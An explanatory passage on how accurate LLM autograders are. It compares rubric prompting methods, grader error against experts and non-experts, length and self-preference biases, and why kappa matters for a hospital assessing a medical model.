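How researchers prompt a grader can greatly change its accuracy. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods for RAND, a research organisation. The simplest gave the model the experts' rubric in a single prompt. Of the other four, one had a model first rewrite the rubric in more detail, another had it check each required item separately, a third had it split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and the fourth used software to search for the best wording with artificial examples.

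The graders scored school essays, answers about specialised biology, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale's range. A dash means the researchers did not use the method on that task.

| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
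| Rubric in a single prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rubric that a model rewrote | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Separate check of each item | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Weighted subcriteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Wording that software chose | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The single prompt was best on three tasks and nearly best on the fourth. Dev and colleagues suspect that the software fitted its wording too closely to the artificial examples, which did not resemble the real outputs well enough. Checking items separately did help smaller models with the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. All five models are now outdated and none was a reasoning model, so a hospital should repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use.

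These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's finding that scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the halo effect. Dev and colleagues measured only the error in the total score, and a grader can get the total right even when its scores for the individual dimensions are too similar.

Dev and colleagues also asked three non-experts to grade essays and another three to grade biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was about three percentage points lower than the non-experts' on the essays, but the difference on the biology answers could be due to chance. The model cost less than a thousandth as much, which makes it a serious alternative to non-expert graders. No additional expert graded the same outputs, so the comparison does not show that the model could replace an expert.

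Average error can also make a grader look better than it is. Hallmen and André built a system that predicts experts' ratings of counselling conversations on a five-point scale, and its predictions were off by 0.70 points on average. Predicting the average rating for every conversation would have produced an average error of 0.82 points, only slightly more. The system's average prediction was 3.28 for conversations that experts rated 2 and 3.94 for those they rated 5. Hallmen and André therefore recommend using it to rank conversations, not to report scores.

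### Why equal agreement does not make a grader interchangeable

An automated grader could agree with the hospital's physicians as well as they agree with one another and still make a different kind of error than they do. That level of agreement therefore doesn't show that the grader can take a physician's place.

Take experts whose scores have a reliability of 0.53. If their errors are independent, any two of them have a correlation of 0.53. Now suppose that quality also accounts for 53% of the variance in the grader's scores, while the other 47% comes from a steady preference for long answers that the experts do not share. If length has nothing to do with quality, the grader's correlation with each expert is:

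√0.53 × √0.53 = 0.53

By this measure, the grader looks like one more expert. Averaging four experts raises the reliability to 0.82, but averaging four runs of the grader does not raise it, because the grader favours longer answers every time. If the model writes longer answers than the hospital's colleagues do, the grader will favour the model no matter how many answers it scores. Si and colleagues (2024) describe this risk as "trading variance for bias".

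A grader with no error would have a correlation of √0.53, or 0.73, with each expert. A very good grader would therefore agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, as happened for accuracy in the ophthalmology study. But a grader that shares a bias with both experts could also reach that level of agreement.

Models from different companies can also share a bias, so using several as graders is not a complete solution. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, four older models used the clinicians' rubric to grade replies to patients without knowing the source. GPT-4 scored replies from a system built on GPT-4 higher than replies from clinicians, which the researchers attribute to a preference for its own writing. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, from other companies, also favoured that system's replies on all four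 criteria, which self-preference alone cannot explain. The graders may have shared a bias towards model-written text, or the replies may have been better by the rubric.

A grader can also match an expert's overall accuracy while making different mistakes. Suppose the hospital's panel judged ten of 100 answers unsafe, and the staff compare the panel's labels with those of a fourth physician and a grader.

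| | Fourth physician | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers caught | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 8 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Agreement with the panel | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.14 |

The physician is overcautious, which takes up some of their colleagues' time, while the grader would approve nine of the ten dangerous answers. Kappa reflects this difference but would not reflect others. A second grader that, like the physician, caught eight unsafe answers and flagged eight safe ones would have the same kappa, even if colleagues had written all eight of the safe answers it flagged.

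The staff should therefore compare the grader with the physicians separately for each source, for short and long answers, and for safe and unsafe ones. They should also check whether the grader gives the same overall result as the physicians in the comparison they care about. If the physicians score the model 0.2 points above the colleagues and the grader scores it 0.6 above, the grader cannot replace the physicians in that comparison, however often the two agree on individual answers.

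An automated grader that does well on one kind of output may not do as well on another. Before the 2024 review of research ideas, Si and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on pairs of conference submissions, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. On the research ideas, the same method matched the reviewers' sorting into top and bottom quarters only 53.3% of the time, and four other automated methods scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. If the hospital tests a grader on questions about painkillers, it should collect new physicians' scores before using the grader for questions about chest pain.
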